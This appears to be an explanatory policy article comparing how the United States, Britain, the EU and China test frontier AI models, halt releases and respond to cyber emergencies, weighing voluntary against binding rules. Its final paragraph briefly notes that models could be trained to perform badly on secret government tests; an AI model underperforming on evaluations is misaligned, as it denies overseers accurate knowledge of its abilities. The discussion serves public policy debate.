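*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, describes what the assessment measures. The company samples at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

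The document lists 31 risks, including content that undermines the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass and still be very good at finding software flaws. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control, but it is guidance and does not require companies to test for them.

The 2023 measures also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A company that built a hacking model only for a state agency would therefore not need this assessment. Official documents describe regulators' powers but give little information about how often regulators use them or whether they treat state projects differently.

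In a major cyber incident, the CAC coordinates the national response under a 2017 emergency plan. The police and the industry ministry carry out their own parts of the response.

### How the four systems compare

| | Is testing compulsory? | Who can halt a release or restrict access? | Who leads in a cyber emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not under the June order | No agency has a general power; the Commerce Department has used export controls | The FBI investigates, and CISA helps victims |
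| Britain | No | No body has a general power; Ofcom can ask a court to block some online services | The NCSC leads the technical response, and the National Crime Agency investigates serious cybercrime |
| European Union | Yes, by the developer, for the most powerful models | The European Commission | National agencies, with EU coordination |
| China | Yes, for most public chatbots | The CAC and other regulators | The CAC coordinates |

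In the United States, a 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, divides the response to cyber emergencies among federal agencies. It long predates AI agents that can run an attack, and it gives no one the power to switch off a model. If attackers used an American model against American hospitals, the FBI and CISA would probably have to ask its developer to act.

Export controls would be an awkward substitute, because an order like the one on Fable 5 is aimed only at foreign nationals. An American criminal could keep using the model if the developer could verify users' nationality.

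### The case for voluntary cooperation

Voluntary arrangements can start quickly. The American agencies finished their framework about two months after Trump signed the order. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. This comparison overstates the advantage of the American approach, because the EU spent part of that time settling definitions that the American framework reportedly leaves vague.

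Companies may tell the government more if they do not fear punishment. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Partly because of those conversations, the NSA warned the public earlier than the companies had expected, and published advice on stronger encryption.

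This case is the best evidence for cooperation, because officials learned of a danger before anyone was known to have exploited it. It also shows the limits of relying on requests, since the administration asked the companies to pause the work and it is unclear whether all of them did.

Supporters also worry that compulsory reviews would slow useful products and help China catch up. How much they would do so depends heavily on the length of the review. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, so a 90-day review of Fable 5.1 would have taken up almost the whole interval, and a 30-day review about a third of it. Reviews could overlap with a developer's own final tests to reduce the delay.

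### The case for binding rules

A developer can simply stay out of a voluntary system, and the least careful developers may have the most reason to. Let *s* be the share of dangerous models that developers submit and *d* the share of those that testers recognise as dangerous. Then

share of dangerous models recognised = *s* × *d*

Whether voluntary or compulsory testing identifies more dangerous models depends largely on which developers stay out of the voluntary system. To use invented figures, suppose developers in a voluntary system submit 60% of dangerous models and cooperate fully, so that testers recognise 90% of those submitted, or 54% of all dangerous models. Under a compulsory system, developers submit 95% but share only what the law demands, so testers recognise 60% of those submitted, or 57% of the total. But if careless developers stay away and the voluntary system receives only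 30% of dangerous models, testers recognise just 27% of the total. The American government has not published a list of participants.

Recognising a danger achieves little if nobody can act on it. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model, while Britain's AI Security Institute can only try to persuade the developer to do so.

The other main argument for binding rules is accountability. The audit described earlier gives some reason to doubt that voluntary promises are enough. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The poll shows public demand for more action but cannot show that binding rules would work.

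Secret criteria make it hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not show that OpenAI received favours. But if officials delayed a rival's model under classified thresholds, outsiders could not check whether OpenAI's models faced the same standard.

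Binding rules can still leave some dangers uncovered. China's compulsory assessment does not test for hacking ability, and California's reporting law does not cover most known misuse. A law that requires the wrong test also takes longer to correct than an agreement would.

Some critics of the American system object to its secrecy, even though they disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said in a public post quoted by Nolan that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears excessive regulation, called the same arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework.

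The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to do badly on them and attackers could learn what worries officials most. It could still publish who makes the decision, which abilities count and how a company can object.
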